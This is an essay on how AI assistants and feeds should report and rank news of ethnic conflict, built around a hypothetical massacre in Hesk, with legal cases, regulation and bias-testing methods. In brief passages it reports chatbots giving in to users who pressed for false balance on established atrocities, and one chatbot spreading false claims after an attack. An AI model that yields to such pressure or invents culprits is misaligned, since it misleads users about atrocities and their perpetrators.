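The tension between calmness and accuracy is easier to see in individual words. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures how language models treat the two sides of international conflicts, separates loaded wording, such as "collateral damage" in place of "civilian casualties", from the portrayal of how serious an act was, such as "incident" in place of "massacre". In practice, one word can both be loaded and describe how serious an act was. "Massacre" expresses horror, but it also conveys that many defenseless people died.

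Whether a writer can drop an emotionally charged word without losing information depends on what else the text contains. If "the massacre in Hesk" becomes "the incident in Hesk", the reader no longer learns that people were killed. If the sentence already reports that a militia killed eleven villagers, leaving out "savagery" removes almost nothing, because readers can recognize the horror from the facts. Replacing "butchers" with "a militia called the River Guard" makes the text calmer and more informative.

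A calmer summary is less accurate if the system dropped facts to achieve that tone. Removing the system's own emotive words usually doesn't reduce accuracy, unless those words convey facts found nowhere else in the text. Expressing doubt also makes a summary less accurate when it obscures established facts. "May constitute violations" is accurate before investigators have finished but misleading after a court has convicted the commander.

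Witnesses' emotive words are different because they are evidence. Peleg asked whether a reporter beside the gas chambers at Auschwitz should remain objective. Loyn replied with Richard Dimbleby's BBC report from the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp. It consists mostly of things Dimbleby saw, such as a mother who begged a sentry for milk for a baby that had been dead for days. He also described an "awful, ghostly procession" of starving prisoners. Those adjectives show how the camp struck someone who was there. A language model was not there, so its own adjectives add no information about the place. If readers need to know how terrible the night in Hesk was, the assistant can quote a survivor.

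### False balance

A developer who instructs an assistant to be even-handed may get a falsely balanced summary. Kryshtal defines false balance as presenting "both sides" when law or strong evidence has already established who was responsible. In that test, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini failed 13% of the basic conversations and every conversation in which the user pressed for balance. Claude Sonnet 4, given extra time to reason, failed 7% of each kind. The test used small samples and an AI judge, but the contrast suggests that a model can resist such pressure.

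Blaming both sides equally is a claim about responsibility that may be wrong, so it is not neutral. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of whether language models detect political bias in news, gives annotators a separate label for articles biased against both Israel and Palestine. One example sentence describes an "endless and futile conflict" in which both sides' forces have again engaged in "senseless violence".

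Treating unequal sides alike can mislead even if every fact is right. As Lynch recounts, an independent panel reviewed the BBC's coverage of Israel and the Palestinians in 2006. It warned that balancing the two sides by formula, when one lives under the other's occupation, could produce "coverage which misleads from the outset".

Loyn is just as critical of false balance, but he sees it in a BBC documentary on Kosovo that Lynch admires. He objects that the documentary recounted more incidents from 1998 with dead Serbs than with dead Albanians. The Serbs had died in isolated attacks, he writes, while Albanians had died by the dozen. A summary of the violence in Hesk could mislead in the same way. Even if an Odal did kill the farmer, "one attack by each side" would equate one death with eleven.

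The assistant can check its wording by swapping the groups. If Odal fighters had killed eleven Marens after an unsolved killing, would it have written "traded deadly attacks"? If not, it shouldn't write that about Hesk.

### A true report that may provoke revenge

An Odal militia could read the restrained summary and attack a Maren village on Saturday. A developer who foresaw this might want to hold the summary back for a few days, but the Odals most likely to take revenge probably live nearby and have already heard about Hesk from survivors. Delay would mainly keep the news from people farther away, including those who could send police or pressure the militia's backers. It would also leave people relying on rumors, which might inflate the death toll from eleven to a hundred.

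Withholding particular details makes more sense. The name of the village where the militiamen's families live would help someone planning revenge and hardly anyone else. It is harder to decide whether to withhold the ethnicity of attackers and victims. Loyn notes that, under their codes of conduct, journalists should leave out racial origins unless they are relevant to the story. In Hesk they are relevant, because other Odals need to know that they may be in danger, and they could not learn this from "armed men killed eleven villagers". "A Maren militia" is still better than "Marens", since it doesn't blame Marens who had no part in the attack.

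Loyn's career shows how little control a reporter has over such consequences. People copied his videos of casualties in Kosovo and took them to Washington, and he believes this led NATO to begin bombing significantly sooner. Whether his reporting did good or harm therefore depends partly on whether the bombing was right, and he has never taken a public position on that. A developer who held back true reports to prevent violence would have to settle questions like that in advance.

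### A warning that people need

Suppose a relief agency reports on Saturday morning that River Guard trucks are on the road to Sarn, the next Odal village. A summary that passes this on will frighten people in Sarn, and it should. A system trained to remove fear could bury the warning, as a feed could. The assistant should put the warning first, give the time and source, and say that nobody has confirmed where the trucks are going.

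False alarms also do damage. If only one such warning in five is true, families will spend four needless nights in the woods for each attack they escape. Most would probably accept that. But some people respond to a warning by attacking first, as the father in the earlier example did when he feared for his street. So the assistant should report where the trucks are and which roads are open, without guessing what the Marens are planning. A warning that "the Marens are coming for Sarn" would make every Maren neighbor look like part of the attack.

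### An atrocity whose perpetrators prefer vague words

The River Guard's commander would be happy with "incident", "clashes" or "the events in Hesk". People who ask for such wording may present it as fairness. In Kryshtal's conversation about Srebrenica, the user explained that Serbian partners had proposed neutral terms such as "the July 1995 killings" so that readers could draw their own conclusions. An AI that softened its wording by default would give one party to a conflict what it wants without being asked.

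The other side can gain from exaggeration. An Odal leader might call Hesk a genocide on Friday morning, when nobody yet knows whether the militia intended to destroy the Odals as a group. An assistant can report that he used the term without adopting it. It should use the most specific description that the evidence supports and express doubt only about what is uncertain. Here, it should state as fact that eleven people died, which nobody disputes, even though it is unclear who fired first.

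### Who may hold back a true report

Moving a report far down a feed can hide it nearly as well as deleting it, and readers are less likely to notice. A government that is fighting one of the groups should not decide which reports to move down, because it would often be judging reports of its own soldiers' crimes. The company that runs the feed has fewer such conflicts of interest, but it cannot reliably predict what effects a report will have. Bob Jobbins, a former BBC news executive whom Loyn quotes, said that whether reporting helps or hinders peace is "a judgement that is made after our reporting".

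That is a reason to keep the grounds for withholding information narrow. A company could reasonably delay a claim while a person checks it, or remove a detail that would help someone find and kill a particular family. The risk of angering Odals is not enough, since it would justify hiding almost any crime against them. For decisions that affect a whole conflict, a named editor should take responsibility, record the reason and set an end time for any delay. People who know both communities should be able to challenge the decision. Warnings can't wait for a committee, so the company would need to write rules for them before a crisis.

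Users should know when a company does this. Loyn's condition for trusting a reporter, which he repeats in Frontline Club's *War and Peace*, applies to assistants too. If an assistant has an aim beyond explaining events, such as keeping readers calm, failing to disclose that aim would mislead them even if every sentence were true.

If an assistant leaves out the word "savagery", a general statement that it uses plain language is probably enough. If it leaves out facts, it should say so beside the summary, for example "We have left out the survivors' names for their safety" or "We are checking reports of a second attack". Some people will then look for the missing details elsewhere, and occasionally the stated reason for withholding a detail would reveal it. But if Odals discovered that an assistant had hidden the deaths in Hesk, they would have little reason to believe it when it told them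 the road out of Sarn was safe.

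## Duties for systems that summarize or rank conflict news

A company whose assistant reports on a massacre already has some legal duties. Criminal law forbids incitement to violence, and European law requires the largest search engines and platforms to look for risks that their systems create. These laws cover only a small part of what can go wrong. For example, the calming summary of Hesk, which left out eleven deaths, would probably be lawful almost everywhere.

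### What the Rwanda tribunal punished

In the best-known court case about media and mass violence, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) convicted three men in 2003 of genocide, incitement to genocide and other crimes. Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had helped found the radio station RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze had edited the newspaper *Kangura*. In 2007 the appeal judges overturned many of the convictions. The ICTR's *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), a summary the court read out with its decision, gives the judges' reasons.

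The judges accepted that RTLM's broadcasts before the president's plane was shot down on April 6, 1994, had stirred up ethnic hatred, but concluded that none directly incited genocide and that prosecutors had not proved they contributed significantly to the killing. They found that some later broadcasts did directly incite genocide and contribute significantly to the killing. Hate speech alone is therefore not incitement to genocide, but a speaker can incite genocide without explicitly calling for it, because judges can consider what an ambiguous phrase would have meant to its audience at the time.

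Incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it, so prosecutors could prove that charge without showing that RTLM had caused any deaths. The genocide charge did require a link to the killings, and the judges found that the later broadcasts had contributed significantly to them. They did not estimate how many killers had joined in because of the broadcasts.

Nahimana's case is the most relevant to companies. The judges reversed his conviction for genocide because they found no evidence that he had played an active part in the later broadcasts. They upheld his conviction for incitement because he could have stopped or punished his staff and did not, and they cut his sentence from life to 30 years. The comparison with AI is loose, because Nahimana was responsible for employees who had committed crimes, and a language model can't commit a crime. But a manager who knows that a product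 keeps producing calls for violence, and leaves it running, would have a similar excuse to Nahimana's, that they took no active part in producing them.

### The Rabat test for incitement

Most hateful speech falls short of incitement to genocide. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In October 2012, experts meeting in Rabat, Morocco, agreed on how to apply this rule. Under their plan, published in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), countries should distinguish between speech that deserves criminal punishment, speech that justifies only a civil lawsuit, and intolerant speech that warrants no legal penalty.

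United Nations guidance lists six criteria for treating a statement as a crime: the context, the speaker, the speaker's intent, the statement's content and form, how widely it spread, and how likely and how imminent action against the targeted group was. Faith4Rights (2022) explains that a statement should meet all six because restrictions on free expression must remain exceptional.

The politician who called Odals "vermin" the day after a militia killed eleven of them had influence, and the context was dangerous. But a court would also need evidence that he meant to promote hatred and that his audience was likely to attack Odals soon. An AI assistant that adopted the word could spread it much further than the rally did, but it would be hard to show that anyone had intended this, so the test would rarely apply to slurs that AI systems produce by accident. Developers could still use the test's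 other criteria to decide which stories need the most care.

A company should not automatically remove whatever a government calls incitement. According to OHCHR, many states fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague laws to persecute minorities. For example, a Maren government could ban Odal reports about Hesk on the grounds that they stir up hatred.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, go further than criminal law but are not binding. Under them, companies should investigate how their work affects human rights, prevent or reduce harm, and help to remedy harm they have caused or contributed to. The risk of grave abuses is higher in conflict zones, so companies should take more care there. For an AI developer, this could mean that as soon as fighting seems likely in a country, it checks how well its assistant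 finds news in that country's languages, without waiting for proof that a bad answer has hurt someone.

### The lawsuit over Facebook and the war in Ethiopia

A case in Kenya could help establish when a company is liable for ranking hateful posts. Gathimba (2026) describes the killing behind the case in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, a viral Facebook post identified a chemistry professor, Meareg Amare, as Tigrayan and linked him to the party fighting the government. Users called him a "snake". Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. On November 3, 2021, three weeks after the first such post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead.

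His son Abrham sued Meta in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International adviser whom posts had also falsely accused, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group. They want about $2 billion in restitution, according to Fortune (2022). In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the High Court of Kenya records that they accuse Meta of recommending incitement and war propaganda to users, failing to remove it, and treating Facebook users in Africa worse than users elsewhere.

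Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service required such disputes to be heard in American courts. In April 2025 the High Court refused to dismiss the case, partly because Facebook had a content review center in Nairobi when the case began. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) notes that the court would not dismiss claims about fundamental rights while the facts were in dispute. The case was then referred to Kenya's chief justice so that he could appoint a panel of judges, and Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025). The parties were still arguing over new evidence in November 2026. The court has not decided whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the murder.

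That will be hard to prove. The killers might have seen the posts because Facebook recommended them or because a friend shared them, or they might not have seen them at all. Meta holds most of the data that could settle this. The claim that Meta should have removed the posts doesn't depend on how they reached each reader.

The most dangerous part of the posts may have been the professor's identity, not the insult. An assistant could create a similar danger in polite language by compiling a list of a university's Tigrayan lecturers for someone who asked.

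### European rules for search engines and chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI must begin assessing and reducing "systemic risks" by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public security.

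It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, and that many answers involve no web search. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a system related to search. An answer about Hesk from the model's memory could be just as misleading as one from a search, so an assessment limited to search would have a large gap.

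The law also concerns risks within the EU, so an assistant that inflamed a war in Ethiopia would fall under it mainly through effects in Europe, such as attacks on Ethiopian refugees there.

Its greatest benefit may be that approved outside researchers can request data to study systemic risks and whether a company's response to them is adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Others could use it to study which outlets an assistant relies on during a war.

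The designation process is slow compared with the technology. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT was well above the user threshold. The extra duties will begin about 15 months after that disclosure, and OpenAI will have replaced its main models more than once by then.

### What developers' own rules leave open

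Developers also publish rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec tells them to be objective by default and to describe significant views fairly when people disagree. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for balanced information and neutral language on contested questions, but does not allow false balance where the evidence is clear.

These rules are sensible but leave many choices open. The word "clashes", for example, is neutral but would mislead readers about Hesk. Models may also fail to follow the rules, as Kryshtal found when users pressed chatbots for balance on established atrocities. Developers therefore need instructions specific enough to check whether a summary follows them.

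### Six requirements for conflict news

An assistant should attribute slurs to the people who used them and never use them in its own voice. Fairly good evidence shows that slurs increase support for non-physical harm, but much of it involves quoted slurs, so attribution may not make them harmless. The better reason for attribution is accuracy, since it lets the assistant report that a politician called the Odals vermin without endorsing that false claim. An assistant can also quote the word only once, keep it out of headlines, and use the group's ordinary name when a user's question contains a slur. The main risk is that a crude filter will mistake quotation for endorsement and remove the whole story.

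A system that summarizes or ranks conflict news should apply the same rule on naming attackers and victims to every side. There is good evidence that news outlets personalize one side's dead more than the other's, and weaker evidence about how this affects readers. A rule to name any victim whom two outlets have named would produce names from only one side if reporters could reach only that side's families. A better rule is to name people from both sides or from neither, and to explain when one side's names are unavailable. Under this rule, readers will sometimes miss a true and moving story about one person.

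Every casualty figure should have a source and a date. "Eleven dead, according to a doctor in Hesk on Friday morning" is more useful than "eleven dead", because readers can judge whether the doctor was in a position to know and whether the figure is out of date. The EBU's audit is strong evidence that assistants often handle sources badly. There is little evidence that a missing source makes readers more hostile, but including the source and date adds only about ten words. If the two sides give different figures, the assistant should report both and say whether anyone independent has checked them.

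After an attack, the assistant should state which facts are still unknown, to avoid false claims like those Grok made about Bondi Beach. Conversations that advised caution also reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the attempt on Trump's life, although a one-line warning in a summary may have a much smaller effect. Some users will prefer a competitor that names a culprit. The assistant must also remove the warning once reporters have confirmed the facts.

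An assistant should never extend blame to a whole group. Headlines that named "Russia" instead of "Putin" had only a modest immediate effect on readers' views of Russians, but an assistant can usually avoid such wording by changing a few words. For example, if a Maren group called the River Guard carried out an attack, the assistant can write "the River Guard" instead of "the Marens". If many Marens supported the attack, it can report the poll or the size of the rally, but it should not write as though every Maren had taken part.

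Companies should not rank conflict news by predicted engagement alone. In an opinion piece that favors the people suing Meta, Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing hateful posts because removal could hurt its engagement figures. Feed experiments offer moderate evidence that ranking can slightly change hostility between parties, but no evidence that it changes support for violence. Changing the ranking may also reduce the time users spend on a platform. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, participants with altered feeds spent 0.2 minutes less a day on Reddit. A platform could add other criteria, such as a report's reliability, its urgency to people nearby, or approval from both sides. An assistant should apply similar criteria when it chooses which reports to read.

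### Exchanging the groups' names

A developer can check whether an assistant treats two groups alike by swapping their names. Suppose the developer collects 200 reports of attacks and makes two versions of each, identical except that Marens attack Odals in one and Odals attack Marens in the other. The assistant summarizes all 400 texts, and reviewers record whether each summary names the attackers' group.

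| Summary names the attackers' group | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| In both versions | 130 |
| Only when the attackers are Odals | 34 |
| Only when the attackers are Marens | 10 |
| In neither version | 26 |

The assistant names Odal attackers in 164 summaries (82%) and Maren attackers in 140 (70%). Models often answer the same request differently, so chance would account for some of the 44 reports with mismatched summaries. But chance mismatches should go in each direction about equally often, and here 34 name only the Odal attackers while 10 name only the Maren attackers. If the assistant treated the groups alike, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand such tests.

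An assistant can pass this test and still be inaccurate or biased. If it described every attack as "clashes" and never named an attacker, the two groups would have identical results. Opposite biases can also cancel out. Suppose half the reports are about riots and half are about police raids. If the assistant names Odals more often in the riot reports and Marens more often in the raid reports, by the same margin, the total will show no difference. Reviewers should look at each kind of event separately and check the summaries for accuracy as well as equal treatment.

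Swapping the two groups' names in a story can also change an assistant's summary for a good reason. If all the police in the region are Marens, the swap creates an Odal police force that does not exist, and the assistant may leave it out because it looks like a mistake. When the groups are real, an assistant with web search may find the original story and correct the altered one. Invented groups avoid these problems, but a model has probably learned no prejudice against them, so the test could miss prejudice against real groups. A developer could test with both real and invented groups and investigate where the results differ.

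The developer supplied the texts, so the test doesn't measure which reports the assistant would find by itself. The assistant could get a perfect score even if its search never finds the Odal radio station.

### Asking one question in several languages

A second test can catch some of those search problems. Suppose the developer asks, "How many people died in Hesk on Thursday?" 50 times each in Maren, Odal and English. Reporters who have been to Hesk agree that eleven people died.

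| Language | Eleven deaths | No deaths | Twenty-one deaths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maren | 36 answers | 14 answers | 0 answers | 7.9 |
| Odal | 40 answers | 0 answers | 10 answers | 13.0 |
| English | 50 answers | 0 answers | 0 answers | 11.0 |

The average is 64% higher in Odal than in Maren because 28% of the Maren answers deny the killings and 20% of the Odal ones repeat an inflated rumor. Most answers are correct in every language, so the assistant is not shading every answer toward what its audience wants to hear. Developers should look at the individual answers, because denials may not be visible in an average.

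Repeating the question also matters, because a developer who asked only once in each language would have about a 58% chance (0.72 × 0.80 × 1.00) of getting "eleven" all three times and missing the problem.

Differences between languages can also have innocent causes. If the developer asks in Maren at 9 a.m. and in Odal at 3 p.m., a new report may have raised the death toll in between. Suzgun and colleagues put each day's questions to all their chatbots in parallel for a similar reason. Translation can also change a question's meaning. If the Odal name "Hesk" covers the surrounding farms and the Maren name covers only the village, two different death tolls could both be right. Fluent speakers should check that the questions mean the same thing.

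Consistent answers across languages can be more misleading than inconsistent ones, because if the assistant relies on the same English article in every language, its answers will agree even when that article is wrong. The Hindi results show that this is a realistic risk. The developer therefore needs people who can read the local reports and establish the right answer independently.

Those people are the expensive part of both tests, and they are also needed after a product launches. Gathimba writes that nearly a year before the war in Ethiopia, the UN expert David Kaye urged social media companies to keep in regular contact with local groups and give them a fast way to report dangerous posts. Local groups that later worked with Meta complained that it responded complacently. An AI company would do little better if it collected such reports but had nobody who could read them.

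### Duties that do not depend on large effects

Most of the six requirements would apply even if AI summaries barely changed anyone's attitudes. Writing "The Marens massacred eleven people" falsely accuses thousands of Marens who were at home that night, even if no reader believes it. Users also deserve to know where a death toll came from and which facts are uncertain. These are ordinary duties of accuracy and fairness, and they take little effort to meet.

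The duty not to help attackers find a victim doesn't depend on evidence of a large average effect either. Almost nobody who reads a professor's address will harm him, but a single reader can. Very few people have a good reason to want a list of Tigrayan lecturers, so refusing to compile one inconveniences few legitimate users.

Other duties depend more on the size of the effects. Redesigning a whole feed to reduce hostility changes what millions of people read and gives a company more influence over politics. The small effects in the feed trials may be reason enough for a company to try this, but they are weak grounds for a law that forces every platform to do so. It is easier to argue against ranking by engagement alone, because a company can add criteria that are valuable in themselves, such as reliability.

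To justify hiding true and relevant facts to keep people calm, a company would need the strongest evidence that doing so would hurt fewer people than publishing them. No experiment on AI summaries comes close to showing this.

Liability for deaths also depends on causation. The families of people killed in Ethiopia could show that Meta treated African users carelessly without showing that better ranking would have saved a particular person. Courts may reasonably require proof of both before ordering compensation for a killing. But a company that waits for proof of causation before fixing its product will act too late to protect people it could have saved.
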